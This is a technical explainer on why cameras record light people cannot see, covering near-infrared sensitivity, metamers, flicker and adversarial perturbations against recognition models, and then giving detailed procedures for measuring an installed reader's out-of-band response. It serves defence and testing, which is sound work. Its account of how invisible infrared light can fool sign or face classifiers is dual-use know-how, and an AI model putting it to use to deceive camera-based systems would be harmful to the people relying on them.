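# Light that cameras record and people cannot see: attacks on optical readers, and how to measure and close the gap

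## How cameras and eyes respond to light

An optical reader is any device that turns light into data a machine acts on, such as a ballot scanner, a barcode reader, a number-plate camera or the camera behind a car's windscreen. Engineers usually tune these devices so that the recorded image resembles what a person would see, and the people in charge of them tend to check them by looking at the ballot or road sign and comparing it with the machine's answer. This check is reliable only where the device and the eye respond to light in the same way, and their responses differ. A camera sensor records some light that people cannot see, as well as flicker too fast for them to notice. It also distinguishes some colours that look identical to a person and fails to distinguish others that look different.

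An attacker can use such a difference to change what a machine reads without bystanders noticing. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) spun a bar of infrared light-emitting diodes (LEDs) in front of a traffic sign. Image classifiers misclassified the sign, although people could not see the light.

The optics behind such attacks is ordinary and mostly a matter of wavelength. People see light of about 400 to 700 nanometres (nm), the visible band, and their sensitivity fades gradually at both ends. Near-infrared light lies just beyond red, and the part relevant to silicon cameras runs from about 700 to 1,000 nm.

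### From photons to charge

A silicon image sensor is a grid of light detectors, one per pixel. When the silicon absorbs a photon, the photon's energy frees an electron, and the pixel collects that electron as charge. After the exposure, circuits measure each pixel's charge and convert it to a number.

A photon can free an electron in silicon only if it has at least the energy of silicon's band gap, about 1.1 electronvolts. A photon's energy in electronvolts is roughly 1,240 divided by its wavelength in nanometres. Green light at 550 nm therefore carries about 2.3 electronvolts per photon and near-infrared light at 850 nm about 1.5, both well above the band gap. Silicon's limit is near 1,100 nm, and it has no cutoff at 700 nm, where human vision ends.

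The response weakens well before the limit, because silicon grows more transparent as the wavelength rises and more photons pass through without freeing an electron. In *IR sensitivity enhancement of CMOS Image Sensor with diffractive light trapping pixels*, Yokogawa, Oshiyama and colleagues (2017) simulated a flat silicon layer 3 micrometres thick, typical of the back-illuminated sensors now common in cameras, and found that it absorbed 12.5 per cent of the light at 850 nm. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023), a paper on photographing the inside of chips through their silicon, reports that a sensor may keep about a tenth of its peak sensitivity at 1,000 nm.

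These figures vary with sensor design. Yokogawa and colleagues at Sony wanted to raise the near-infrared response for security cameras and personal authentication. They etched microscopic pyramids into the silicon and built walls between the pixels, which raised sensitivity at 850 nm by 80 per cent. A newer sensor in the same housing can therefore respond more strongly to invisible light than the one it replaces.

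An electron freed by an 850 nm photon is identical to one freed by a 550 nm photon, so a pixel's value does not indicate the wavelength of the light. The eye's light-sensitive cells have the same limitation, because their output depends only on how many photons they absorb per second. Vision scientists call this univariance.

### Colour filters and the infrared-cut filter

Silicon cannot distinguish colours, so manufacturers put a small colour filter over each pixel. The usual layout, the Bayer pattern, repeats a block of four pixels, two under green filters, one under red and one under blue. Each filter passes mainly the colour it is named for within the visible band, but outside that band the dyes largely stop filtering. In the sensors that Yokogawa and colleagues built, the red filter was almost transparent above 700 nm, and the blue and green filters gradually became transparent as the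 wavelength increased.

As wavelength increases in the near infrared, a colour pixel's silicon absorbs less light, while the filter above it lets more through. These opposing trends would explain the second, lower hump that Kühr and colleagues describe in the curves of typical colour sensors, between about 800 and 900 nm. The hump can be high. For one unfiltered camera module, *iFO (infrared Fish Observation)*, a description of an underwater video system, gives a green pixel's response as 35 at 850 nm and 90 at 555 nm. The curve is relative, so the ratio of nearly two fifths is safer to use than either number.

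Some colour sensors behave differently. The surgical camera in *A single-chip, dual-gain color–NIR camera for fluorescence-guided lung and breast cancer surgery* has filters made of thin reflecting layers instead of dye, and its red, green and blue filters pass on average only about 10 per cent of light between 800 and 900 nm. The label "colour camera" on a data sheet is therefore not enough to determine how a camera responds to near-infrared light.

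The extra response distorts colours in ordinary photographs. *How does IR light influence camera color reproduction?*, by the camera maker Adimec, compares pictures of one scene with and without near-infrared light. Grass, which reflects much of this light, shifts towards red, while a plastic colour chart changes less. Retuning the colour processing restores some of the colour but adds noise. It cannot restore all of it, because the pixel values do not record how many photons arrived at each wavelength.

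The standard remedy is an infrared-cut filter, a sheet or coating in front of the sensor that passes visible light and blocks near-infrared. Most consumer cameras have one. The filter's cut-off need not match the limit of human vision. Yokogawa and colleagues took their visible-light photographs with a filter that cut off at 750 nm, and a camera with such a filter still collects light between 700 and 750 nm, where the eye responds very weakly.

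Many optical readers lack an infrared cut filter for good reason. A security camera that has to work at night needs near-infrared light. Besides a fixed band-pass filter, Adimec lists two common designs for day-and-night use: a cut filter that slides out of the way after dark, or no cut filter at all. A camera with a sliding filter responds to light differently by day and by night, so a daytime test doesn't measure its night-time response.

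### The two response integrals

All these parts multiply. Take a surface under some light. The output of one colour channel $k$ of the reader is

$$r_k = \int E(\lambda)\,S(\lambda)\,T(\lambda)\,Q_k(\lambda)\,d\lambda$$

where $E(\lambda)$ is the light that falls on the surface at wavelength $\lambda$, $S(\lambda)$ is the fraction the surface reflects, $T(\lambda)$ is the fraction that lens, window and infrared-cut filter transmit, and $Q_k(\lambda)$ is the channel's sensitivity, meaning the pixel's colour filter and the silicon together. Exposure time and gain scale the result. If a lamp shines straight into the lens, the lamp's own spectrum takes the place of $E(\lambda)S(\lambda)$.

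The eye has three kinds of cone, the cells that serve colour vision, most sensitive to long, middle and short wavelengths. Each has a response of the same form:

$$c_j = \int E(\lambda)\,S(\lambda)\,C_j(\lambda)\,d\lambda$$

The curves $C_j(\lambda)$ include the filtering of light by the eye's lens and by a yellow pigment over the central retina. *Formulae for generating standard and individual human cone spectral sensitivities* (Stockman and Rider, 2023) gives formulas for these curves that reproduce the international standard. In that standard, the lens passes 1.7 per cent of the light at 400 nm, and the pigment passes about 45 per cent at 460 nm. Both vary between people, so $C_j$ describes an average observer.

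In practice, engineers replace the integral with a sum over narrow bands. In *Limitations of Data-Driven Spectral Reconstruction*, Fu, Souza and colleagues (2024) write the camera model as the product of two matrices, one containing the scene's spectrum at each pixel and the other containing the three sensitivity curves. The four public data sets they examined all cover 400 to 700 nm in 31 bands, so a designer who simulates a reader with such data leaves out the near-infrared.

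The gap between eye and reader now has an exact meaning. Suppose somebody changes the light or the surface. The change shifts the eye's responses by $\Delta c_j$ and the reader's by $\Delta r_k$. People miss it and the reader records it when

$$|\Delta c_j| < \theta_j \ \text{ for all three cones, and } \ |\Delta r_k| > n_k \ \text{ for at least one channel,}$$

where $\theta_j$ is the smallest change a person notices under the viewing conditions and $n_k$ is the channel's noise. (Real thresholds apply to combinations of the cone signals, so the cone-by-cone version is a simplification.) Meeting both conditions does not by itself make an attack. The recorded change must also alter the machine's decision.

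*Seeing nonspectral colors with single wavelength stimulation in two-photon vision* (Emmerich, Gil and colleagues, 2025) reports that the eye's ordinary sensitivity at 850 nm is about a million times lower than at the long-wavelength cones' peak near 560 nm. At 850 nm, the green pixel of the underwater camera kept nearly 40 per cent of its response at 555 nm. Relative to visible light, that pixel is therefore some 400,000 times more responsive at 850 nm than the eye. An infrared-cut filter that weakens 850 nm light a thousandfold reduces this ratio to about 400, which is still large. With the filter in place, a source needs a thousand times more power to lift the reader's signal above its noise. Out-of-band rejection is the factor by which the whole optical path weakens light outside the intended band. To know it for an installed reader, someone has to measure the curves in a laboratory or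 estimate them on site.

### Two directions of mismatch

An optical reader can record light that people cannot see. The plainest example is a sign lit by a near-infrared lamp. A person sees the sign as unlit, but an unfiltered camera records a bright patch that Kühr and colleagues describe as red, purple or magenta, depending on the sensor.

People can also see things that a reader cannot record. Some readers are designed to work in the near-infrared. *A Robust Head Tracking System Based on Monocular Vision and Planar Templates* describes a camera that follows infrared LEDs through a filter that removes everything below 750 nm, so visible colour contributes nothing to its image. Print can vanish too, because most dyes and pigments are somewhat transparent in the near-infrared (*Color Restoration of RGBN Multispectral Filter Array Sensor Images*). A coloured stamp that is obvious to a person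 could leave almost no mark in the image. Ink can also disappear under visible light. A scanner with only a red lamp has $E(\lambda)$ near zero outside the red, and red ink reflects red light about as well as white paper does, so the ink does not show up in the scan.

This second direction protects a reader against some attacks and exposes it to others. Attacks on visible-light face recognition transfer poorly to near-infrared systems, according to *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025), partly because those systems filter out visible light. The paper also cites earlier work in which printed glasses fooled a near-infrared system, though the print was conspicuous to people. A guard might notice the glasses and stop the wearer, but if no guard is nearby, the conspicuous print does little to hinder the attack.

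### How invisible is near-infrared light?

Human vision does not end sharply at any wavelength. Published upper limits range from 700 to 780 nm, and each is a convention about where sensitivity becomes negligible. The cones' sensitivity curves continue past all of these limits, falling over more than six powers of ten. Based on the figure from Emmerich and colleagues, a source at 850 nm would need about a million times the power of a source at 560 nm to excite the long-wavelength cones equally.

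In *High-Fidelity NIR-LED Direct-View Display System for Authentic Night Vision Goggle Simulation Training*, Zeng, Xu and Qiu (2025) tested seven types of near-infrared LED for a pilot-training display meant to be bright in night-vision goggles and dark to the naked eye. In a darkroom with less than a hundred-thousandth of a lux of ambient light, they raised the current through each type until a red glow appeared. The 780 nm LEDs glowed at 35 microamperes. Those at 810 to 850 nm also glowed at currents in the microampere range, and those at 880 and 900 nm glowed at 2 milliamperes. The 940 nm LEDs showed no glow up to 25 milliamperes, the most the parts could carry.

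Faint light is easiest to see in the dark, so an LED that visibly glows in a darkroom may be invisible on a lit street. The glow can also be seen outside the laboratory. *Camera Traps Can Be Heard and Seen by Animals* reports that one of its researchers saw a faint red glow from an infrared wildlife camera in absolute darkness. A claim that a signal is invisible should therefore state the wavelength, the source's intensity, the ambient light in lux, the viewing distance, and whether the observers' eyes had adapted to the dark. Longer wavelengths are harder to see, but silicon also responds to them less, so moving from 850 to 940 nm reduces both the light's visibility to people and the camera's response.

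Very short, intense laser pulses are an exception. Two infrared photons can act together on a cone as one photon of half the wavelength, and people have seen pulsed lasers at up to 1,200 nm this way. Emmerich and colleagues had five volunteers match the colours they saw, which ran from red through purple to blue as the wavelength rose from 730 to 920 nm. The integrals above do not cover this effect, because doubling the laser's power more than doubles the response. The effect matters little for LEDs.

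### Metamers: the gap inside the visible band

Even a perfect infrared-cut filter does not remove every difference between a camera and the eye. Two lights with different spectra are metamers for an observer if they produce the same responses in that observer. Because the curves $Q_k$ differ from the curves $C_j$, two lights that are metamers for the eye may not be metamers for the camera.

A toy example with three wavelengths shows this. The sensitivities below are invented round numbers, with the short-wavelength cone and the blue channel set to zero. Light A is 10 units of yellow, light B is 5 units of green plus 10 of red, and light C is 5 units of green plus 5 of red. Each response is the sum of amount times sensitivity across the wavelengths.

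| Response | Green, 530 nm | Yellow, 580 nm | Red, 630 nm | Light A | Light B | Light C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-wavelength cone | 2 | 3 | 2 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Middle-wavelength cone | 4 | 2 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Camera, red channel | 0 | 2 | 4 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Camera, green channel | 4 | 2 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

A and B look the same to a person, but the camera's red channel reads twice as high for one as for the other. The camera records identical values for A and C, which a person can tell apart. All the wavelengths in these lights are visible, so an infrared-cut filter would not help.

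The two sets of metamers would coincide only if the camera's curves were fixed mixtures of the eye's, a requirement called the Luther condition. *Designing Color Filters that Make Cameras More Colorimetric* (2020) writes it as $X = QM$, where some $3 \times 3$ table of numbers $M$ turns the camera's curves $Q$ into the standard curves of human colour matching $X$. The toy camera fails, since no mixture of the two cone rows gives 0, 2, 4. Real cameras come closer, but measurements of 28 cameras cited in *PEACE-TEST-PROTOCOL* (2026) show that they meet the condition only approximately. That paper is about examination sheets that only candidates with special glasses can read. It considers printing them in two inks that match to the naked eye, but rejects the idea because an unfiltered camera might read the page anyway. The same passage notes that colour vision varies between people, which makes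 an attack harder because inks that match for the standard observer will generally not match exactly for a particular person.

Software cannot recover spectral differences that the sensor has merged. Fu and colleagues point to a photograph of a real pepper and a fake one whose red, green and blue values at two sample points are (86, 21, 10) and (86, 21, 8), although the spectra differ substantially in the red. A neural network trained to infer spectra from such values predicted nearly the same spectrum for both. A later paper, *Uncertainty Quantification in HSI Reconstruction using Physics-Aware Diffusion Priors and Optics-Encoded Measurements* (Romero, Fu and colleagues, 2025), tested a network that also estimated its own uncertainty. For one of two metamers, the true spectrum lay outside the range the network gave. Results improved when the lens blurred each wavelength differently, because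 the two spectra then produced different images.

### Flicker and the rolling shutter

The integrals so far apply to steady light, but much artificial light is not steady. LED drivers commonly set brightness by switching the LED on and off very fast, so the average brightness equals the full brightness times the fraction of each cycle in which the LED is on. Zeng and colleagues recorded a cycle of 51.2 microseconds in one measurement, which is nearly 20,000 cycles a second. The eye averages light over a much longer time, so people see a steady glow.

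A camera averages too, but only over its exposure time, and most cameras do not expose the whole image at once. With a rolling shutter, the sensor exposes the image rows one after another. If $P(t)$ is the light's power at time $t$, row number $y$ collects

$$r(y) \propto \int_{t_0 + y\,d}^{\,t_0 + y\,d + t_{\mathrm{exp}}} P(t)\,dt$$

where $d$ is the delay from one row to the next and $t_{\mathrm{exp}}$ the exposure time. When the exposure is short compared with the flicker cycle, some rows coincide with the bright phase and others with the dark one, and the image shows stripes across a surface that looks evenly lit to a person. When it covers a whole number of cycles, every row collects the same amount and the stripes disappear.

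Cameras automatically shorten their exposure in bright light. The infrared display of Kühr and colleagues draws its pattern with rotating LEDs, so a camera records the complete pattern only if the exposure lasts at least one rotation. In daylight, the exposure of typical cameras is too short, so the attack works on them only at dawn or night. Flicker stripes, by contrast, are sharper with a short exposure, although strong daylight also dilutes the light from the lamp that causes them.

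### Why a small change can mislead a recognition model

A recorded change does harm only if the software draws a wrong conclusion from it. An adversarial perturbation is a change to a scene or image that somebody has chosen to make a recognition model give a wrong answer. In the purely digital version, with $x$ the image and $f$ the model, the attacker looks for a $\delta$ such that

$$f(x+\delta) \neq f(x), \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

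Under the second condition, no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. A common choice is 8/255, or 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, a change people hardly notice. Models fail under such changes because training rewards any pattern that helps to predict the label, whether or not a person would use it. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to features like these, which are widespread in standard data sets but which people do not perceive. It adds that an attack made for one model often works on others.

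People identify a stop sign by its shape, lettering and place at a junction, and would dismiss a coloured smudge on it as dirt or glare. A classifier uses only the pixel values in the image. If its training pictures came from cameras with infrared-cut filters, it has probably never processed a magenta patch like the one an infrared lamp leaves. Unless it can abstain, it will still pick one of its known categories.

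Outside the computer, making an attack more effective normally makes it more visible. Physical perturbations have to survive changes in lighting, angle and distance, and *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) observes that they are often more conspicuous than digital ones for that reason. The optical gap loosens this constraint. The limit $\varepsilon$ is meant to keep changes too small for people to notice, but a near-infrared source can go unnoticed because the eye has low sensitivity to it, even while it changes the reader's pixel values by far more than 8 steps. Someone looking at the recorded image instead of the sign would often see the patch at once.

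## Measuring which wavelengths the installed reader records

An infrared lamp can mark a reader's image only if the reader responds at the lamp's wavelength, and few owners know whether theirs does. *Standardized spectral and radiometric calibration of consumer cameras* (Burggraaff, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) reports that manufacturers do not provide response curves and that the curves vary widely between camera models. The curves peak at similar wavelengths, near 600 nm for red, 520 nm for green and 470 nm for blue, but differ mainly at the edges, including where the ultraviolet and near-infrared responses end. An attacker who wants to stay unseen would use wavelengths at those edges, so somebody has to measure the installed reader's response there.

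Most of the method already exists in EMVA 1288, the European Machine Vision Association's standard for characterising image sensors and cameras, which describes how to measure spectral response (EMVA, 2021). Its default set-up is a bare sensor on a laboratory bench, so several steps have to change to measure a complete reader in its housing.

### Fixing the unit and getting raw numbers

The test should cover the whole reader as it is used, including its outer window or windscreen, lens, filter, sensor and image processing. The transmittance of each layer of glass multiplies the response, as in the integral for $r_k$. Testing a car camera without its windscreen can give a different result, because some windscreens absorb near-infrared to keep the car cool and others do not.

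Knowing the sensor's part number is also not enough to tell which wavelengths the reader records. Burggraaff and colleagues counted one Sony sensor in 12 smartphone models from 10 manufacturers, and any of those manufacturers may put different glass in front of it. Kühr and colleagues photographed their infrared display using one type of sensor, with and without an infrared-cut filter. Two sign classifiers got every image wrong without the filter and every image right with it.

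Next, the assessor needs pixel values proportional to the light. Burggraaff and colleagues tested seven cameras and found that their raw data were highly linear but their JPEG files were not. Making a JPEG involves a tone curve, lossy compression and a reduction to 8 bits. It also involves demosaicing, which fills in the two missing colours at each pixel from its neighbours and so mixes the channels. To avoid this mixing, Burggraaff and colleagues split every raw image into four, with one image for the red pixels, one for the blue pixels and one for each of the two sets of green pixels.

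Many optical readers give no raw output. EMVA's *Release 4 General*, a companion document to the linear standard, covers cameras that are not linear or do not provide raw data. An assessor can also run a spectral test without raw data by raising the source's power at each wavelength until a patch reaches the same chosen pixel value, then recording that power. Because the output value is always the same, the shape of the tone curve does not affect the comparison. This works only with exposure and colour settings locked, and software that mixes the colour channels still makes the result for each channel less distinct. If a reader outputs only a decoded number or a vote, the assessor needs a service mode from the manufacturer.

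### Stepping through the spectrum

According to *Spectral Sensitivity Estimation Without a Camera* (2023), the gold standard for measuring which wavelengths a camera records is a monochromator in a light-tight enclosure. A monochromator takes light from a broad-spectrum lamp and lets out one narrow band at a time. The camera either receives this light directly or photographs an evenly reflecting tile lit by it, while a second instrument measures the same light for reference.

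*A low-cost ultraviolet-to-infrared absolute quantum efficiency characterization system of detectors* (2022) describes an inexpensive version of this setup. Light from the monochromator enters an integrating sphere, a hollow ball whose white interior scatters it evenly. The light leaves through a port and reaches the sensor about ten port diameters away, under a cardboard box that keeps out room light. A photodiode calibrated by NIST, the US standards institute, covers 200 to 1,100 nm. The monochromator accounts for about four-fifths of the combined price of the monochromator, sphere and photodiode.

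EMVA asks for a band less than 10 nm wide at half its height, and for steps no larger than twice that width, so that no part of the spectrum goes untested. The scan should run at least from 350 to 1,100 nm, and down to about 200 nm for sensors made for ultraviolet. A reader with a glass lens may record little at the short end, but a few extra steps there take little time and show whether that is true.

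At each step the tester averages the pixel values, subtracts the average of a dark image and divides by the light received. For a bare sensor, EMVA writes

$$\eta(\lambda) = \frac{\mu_y(\lambda) - \mu_{y.\mathrm{dark}}}{K\,\mu_p(\lambda)}$$

where $\eta$ is the quantum efficiency, the share of arriving photons that end up as collected electrons. $\mu_y$ and $\mu_{y.\mathrm{dark}}$ are the mean pixel values with and without light, $K$ is the number of digital steps per electron, and $\mu_p$ is the mean number of photons that hit a pixel during the exposure.

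The photon count comes from the calibrated photodiode, which EMVA puts exactly where the sensor was. That position is wrong for an installed reader. A photodiode behind the lens receives light that the lens has already filtered, so the division removes the lens from the result. The same applies to EMVA's optional test of a camera with its lens, since its calibration also takes place behind the lens. To capture the full path, the photodiode belongs in front of the outermost window. A relative response is then enough:

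$$s_k(\lambda) = \frac{y_k(\lambda) - d_k}{t\,N(\lambda)}$$

Here $y_k$ is the mean raw value of channel $k$, $d_k$ is the dark value at the same exposure time $t$, and $N$ is the number of photons per second that reach the window. The gain has to stay fixed throughout. Photodiodes measure power, but $N$ is proportional to power times wavelength, so a microwatt at 850 nm carries about 1.55 times as many photons as one at 550 nm.

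EMVA puts the accuracy of such a calibration at 3 to 5 per cent and calls for the photodiode to be recalibrated at least every second year. An error of 5 per cent is harmless here, because a filtered reader's response can differ by a factor of several thousand between green and near-infrared. The difficulty is measuring two responses that far apart at all.

*Seeing like a Cephalopod* (2025), a study of colour vision with a monochrome camera, dealt with a milder form of the problem. The response of its sensors fell rapidly from 700 to 1,000 nm. The experimenters used 1,000 nm, where the signal was weakest, as the reference and dimmed the source at every other wavelength until the signals matched. This also kept the shorter wavelengths from overexposing the image.

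With a good filter in place, that range of adjustment may be too small. EMVA allows more than one scan with different exposure times, provided the tester takes dark images for each exposure time, before and after each sweep. Suppose a reader records 2,000 steps above dark in 10 milliseconds at 550 nm, but only 67 steps in one second at 850 nm, with the same photon rate. That is 200 steps per millisecond at 550 nm and 0.067 at 850 nm, a ratio of about 3,000. A single scan at 10 milliseconds would have shown only two-thirds of a step at 850 nm, which a hasty tester would have recorded as zero.

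The tester can also make the opposite mistake and record an infrared leak that does not exist. Most monochromators use a diffraction grating, and a grating set to 850 nm also sends out light at half that wavelength, 425 nm, unless a filter blocks it. An infrared-cut filter passes 425 nm freely, so the blue pixels respond and the tester records an infrared response. To check for this, the tester can put glass that blocks everything below about 700 nm in front of the source, which removes the false response but barely changes a true near-infrared one.

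### Angles, modes and further units

In EMVA's default geometry, light reaches the sensor within about 3.6 degrees of straight on, but an installed reader receives light from its whole field of view. The assessor should therefore repeat the near-infrared steps with the source at the centre of the image, halfway out and in a corner. The assessor should also repeat them with the source just outside the frame, because light from there can scatter inside the lens.

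Image corners are also darker for ordinary reasons. Burggraaff and colleagues found that the correction for uneven brightness varied by up to a factor of 2.79 across the field of view. Comparing the response at 850 nm with the response at 550 nm at the same spot in the image cancels most of this effect, and any remaining change with position comes from the glass.

Day and night modes need separate scans. *Physics-Based Adversarial Attack on Near-Infrared Human Detector for Nighttime Surveillance Camera Systems* (Niu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes surveillance cameras that switch modes by light level. In night mode, they move the infrared-cut filter aside and light the scene with infrared LEDs around the lens, typically at about 850 nm.

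How many readers to scan depends partly on how common faults are. If one reader in ten has a badly seated filter, three randomly chosen readers will all be sound about 73 per cent of the time. It takes 29 readers to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one bad one. Running 29 monochromator scans is impractical, so it makes sense to scan a few readers fully and give the rest a quicker check.

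### The cheaper check with LEDs

A quicker version of the test replaces the monochromator with a few LEDs of known wavelength. Vision Systems Design's *EMVA-1288 Standard* describes commercial camera test systems with an optional source for up to 16 wavelengths between 365 and 950 nm. For a field check, a green LED as the reference, one ultraviolet LED and two or three near-infrared LEDs will reveal a missing filter in minutes. The assessor locks the exposure, takes one image with each LED lit alone and one with all of them off, and subtracts the all-off image from the others. If the assessor also measures each LED's output with a photodiode, the results give a rough ratio of the reader's responses at those wavelengths. Without those measurements, the test can show only that the reader responds, and an image could be blank because the LED was too faint.

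LEDs leave gaps between the wavelengths they test. If each emits over a band about 25 nm wide, sixteen of them cover at most 400 of the 585 nm between 365 and 950 nm. A filter coating with a narrow leak at 800 nm would pass a test at 780 and 850 nm, but an 800 nm laser could still get through. The range of that commercial source also stops at 950 nm, while silicon responds weakly up to about 1,100 nm. An LED check can therefore find gross changes in a reader whose full response curve has already been measured, but it is a poor substitute for the first scan.

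Other cheap methods avoid special light sources. *Spectral Sensitivity Estimation Without a Camera* reviews some thirty years of indirect techniques. Typically, the tester photographs targets of known colour under known light and solves for the sensitivity curves that best explain the pixel values. Researchers developed these methods because monochromators are expensive. They can serve well for colour work but look much less promising for finding an infrared leak. They need targets whose reflectances differ at the wavelength being tested, and Niu and colleagues found that differently coloured materials have nearly the same reflectance around 850 nm. If all 24 patches on a chart reflect alike at that wavelength, they provide little more information about the camera's sensitivity there than one patch would.

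### What datasheets and EMVA 1288 provide

A sensor maker's datasheet usually has a graph of the bare sensor's response against wavelength, which is the right place to begin. The graph usually has a linear scale, so a leak of one thousandth of the peak is only a tenth of a millimetre high on a plot ten centimetres tall. The buyer should therefore ask for the numbers or a logarithmic plot before accepting a camera maker's curve for a filtered camera.

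An EMVA 1288 datasheet may not show which wavelengths a camera records, because the standard makes the spectral scan optional. The compulsory tests measure efficiency, noise, saturation and linearity in one narrow band close to the peak response, or one band for each channel of a colour camera. Two cameras could therefore have identical compulsory results although only one has an infrared-cut filter. A published spectral curve may also omit detail. The efficiency of some sensors ripples with wavelength, and the ripples differ from one sensor to the next, so EMVA allows makers to smooth the curve if they describe how.

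The camera maker Basler publishes no EMVA 1288 data for its colour models. Basler's *About EMVA1288 Reports for Color Sensors* attributes this to the lack of a compliant measurement method, though it acknowledges that the standard defines a procedure for colour sensors. Basler instead offers an approximation that combines the response curve from the monochrome sensor's datasheet with the transmittance of the infrared-cut filter. This is sensible for a designer choosing between cameras, but it is weak evidence about a particular installed reader because the curves describe the parts, not how they were assembled.

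The camera supplier Adimec asks for a detailed response curve of the complete optical path to retune a camera's colours for a customer's system.

EMVA requires the maker to state on the datasheet whether the figures come from a single camera or are typical, guaranteed, or guaranteed over the product's lifetime. The datasheet must also give the settings used during the test, the optional measurements made, and the release of the standard followed.

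The last item needs attention because sources disagree on the current edition. In August 2026, EMVA's *Downloads* page listed Release 4.0, in effect since 21 June 2021, and no later release. But Wiley Industry News' *Transformation of EMVA 1288 into ISO 24942* (2025) refers to a "latest Release 4.1", which a working group of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is developing into an international standard. EMVA says it made its proposal to ISO in 2023. Until the ISO text appears, Release 4.0 is the safe edition to cite, and the citation should include the release number.

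Release 4.0 is also more useful here than its predecessor. EMVA's *New Release 4.0 in Effect* lists a wavelength range extended to cover ultraviolet through short-wave infrared, the option of measuring a camera with its optics, and the separate method for cameras with unknown processing. An older datasheet may lack all of these.

### How much rejection is enough

Out-of-band rejection at a given wavelength is the inverse of the fraction $T(\lambda)$ that window, lens and filter together transmit:

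$$R(\lambda) = \frac{1}{T(\lambda)}$$

A filter that passes one part in 1,000 has a rejection of 1,000, which suppliers also write as an optical density of 3. Scanning an installed reader instead gives the ratio of its response inside the intended band to its response outside it. That ratio includes the effects of the colour filters and the silicon, and it can be several times larger or smaller than $R$. A specification has to state which of the two numbers it uses.

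Suppose, for illustration, that a sensor converts 60% of photons at 550 nm and 20% at 850 nm into electrons. The loss of green light in the glass is small enough to ignore. A pixel imaging a green surface needs about 16,700 photons to collect 10,000 electrons. Photons arrive at random, so the electron count varies from frame to frame. This variation, called shot noise, is roughly the square root of the count, here 100 electrons.

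If the same number of 850 nm photons also arrive, they add about 3,333 electrons without a filter, a third of the green signal. Behind the filter with a rejection of 1,000, they add 3.3 electrons, far below the noise. The filter's rejection and the silicon's threefold lower efficiency at 850 nm together give this reader a response ratio of 3,000.

An attacker need not stop at the same number of photons. The table gives the electrons added by stronger sources.

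| 850 nm photons, relative to the green light | No filter | Rejection 1,000 | Rejection 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3,333 | 3.3 | 0.03 |
| 100 times | 333,333 | 333 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 times | 33 million | 33,333 | 333 |

At 100 times the strength, the leak behind the first filter is 333 electrons, more than three times the noise. (The largest entries exceed what a pixel can hold, so the real image would simply be white there.) No rejection figure is sufficient in itself. It has to go with the strongest source that the designer assumes, compared at the reader's window. If $M$ is the strength of that source relative to the green light, $N_p$ the number of green photons, $\eta$ the efficiency at the source's wavelength and $\sigma$ the largest leak the designer will accept, then

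$$R \ge \frac{\eta\,M\,N_p}{\sigma}$$

With $M = 100$ and $\sigma = 100$ electrons, the answer is about 3,300.

That figure is too lenient for two reasons. First, the leak also adds electrons to dark areas, which have less noise to hide it. If a black letter on the surface returns only 400 electrons, its shot noise is 20, and the 333 extra electrons nearly double its brightness. Keeping the leak below that noise requires a rejection of about 16,700. Second, software combines many pixels. Averaging over a patch of 400 pixels reduces the noise on the green surface from 100 electrons to 5 but leaves the leak unchanged, so the required rejection rises to about 67,000. This calculation shows when software could detect the leak, but only a recognition test can show whether the leak changes the machine's answer.

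### Errors that hide a leak

Automatic exposure is the most common source of error, since nearly every camera has it switched on. When the tester lights an infrared lamp, the camera shortens its exposure, so the overall brightness hardly changes and other parts of the image become darker, as Niu and colleagues note. The tester can check for this by including a patch lit by steady visible light in a corner of the scene, out of reach of the test lamp. If the patch's raw value drops when the lamp comes on, the exposure has changed. The exposure time stored in the image file is a less reliable check. Burggraaff and colleagues found such stored values unreliable and took their settings from the camera controls where they could.

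White balance can hide a leak even at fixed exposure, because it multiplies each colour channel by its own factor so that neutral surfaces come out with equal red, green and blue (Tedla, Little and colleagues, 2025, *Off the Planckian Locus*). Suppose a white card has raw values of 100, 200 and 120, and an infrared lamp adds 50 to each. The camera rescales the new values of 150, 250 and 170 to be equal, and again shows a white card. In an Adimec photograph taken without an infrared-cut filter, a white building looked slightly red. Retuning the white balance made the building whiter, although the infrared light was still there.

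The change is visible in the factors themselves. In the example, the multiplier for red drops from 2.0 to about 1.7. Coloured surfaces also fade, because the leak adds the same amount to strong and weak channels. Raw data avoid the problem. An untrained eye may miss the leak in any case, because it looks like a grey haze. It has no tint because the three channels of a colour sensor respond almost equally at these wavelengths, as Niu and colleagues found.

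Saturation makes a strong response look weak. A pixel that can hold 20,000 electrons records 20,000 even when the light would have freed 333,333, so the calculated response is nearly 17 times too low. In a scan, saturation appears as a curve with a flat top. A second image at half the power can confirm it, because an unsaturated value halves while a saturated one stays the same. EMVA fits its response line only to values up to 70 per cent of saturation. The colour of a patch close to a bright source is equally unreliable. Kühr and colleagues found more red and blue values above 250 than green ones around the saturated part of their display.

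Filters that leak at steep angles pass every test done straight on. Many infrared-cut filters work by interference between thin coatings, and the wavelengths such a coating blocks become shorter as the light tilts. For a coating with effective refractive index $n$, a boundary at $\lambda_0$ moves to about

$$\lambda_\theta = \lambda_0\sqrt{1 - \left(\frac{\sin\theta}{n}\right)^2}$$

at an angle $\theta$. With $n = 1.8$ and light at 45 degrees, the boundary shifts down by 8 per cent. If the filter blocks everything up to 1,000 nm head on, it blocks only up to about 920 nm at that angle, and a 940 nm LED gets through. In the image, the ratio of near-infrared to green response climbs towards the corners. A filter in front of a wide-angle lens receives such angles directly. Behind the lens they are usually smaller, though a lens with a very wide aperture (f/1.4) sends light to the filter at up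 to about 20 degrees even in the middle of the picture. Filters of absorbing glass do not shift in this way.

A night mode that removes the filter can undo a good daytime result. In the worked example, the signal from the equal-strength source rises from 3.3 to 3,333 electrons when the camera switches. With the infrared LED and the exposure held constant, the test patch suddenly brightens, and on many cameras the picture turns grey at the same time. The assessor should lower the room light step by step until the filter moves out, then raise it until the filter returns, recording the light level in lux each time. The two levels often differ, so at dusk the filter can be in or out at the same light level. The assessor should also check whether a schedule or a remote command can switch the mode.

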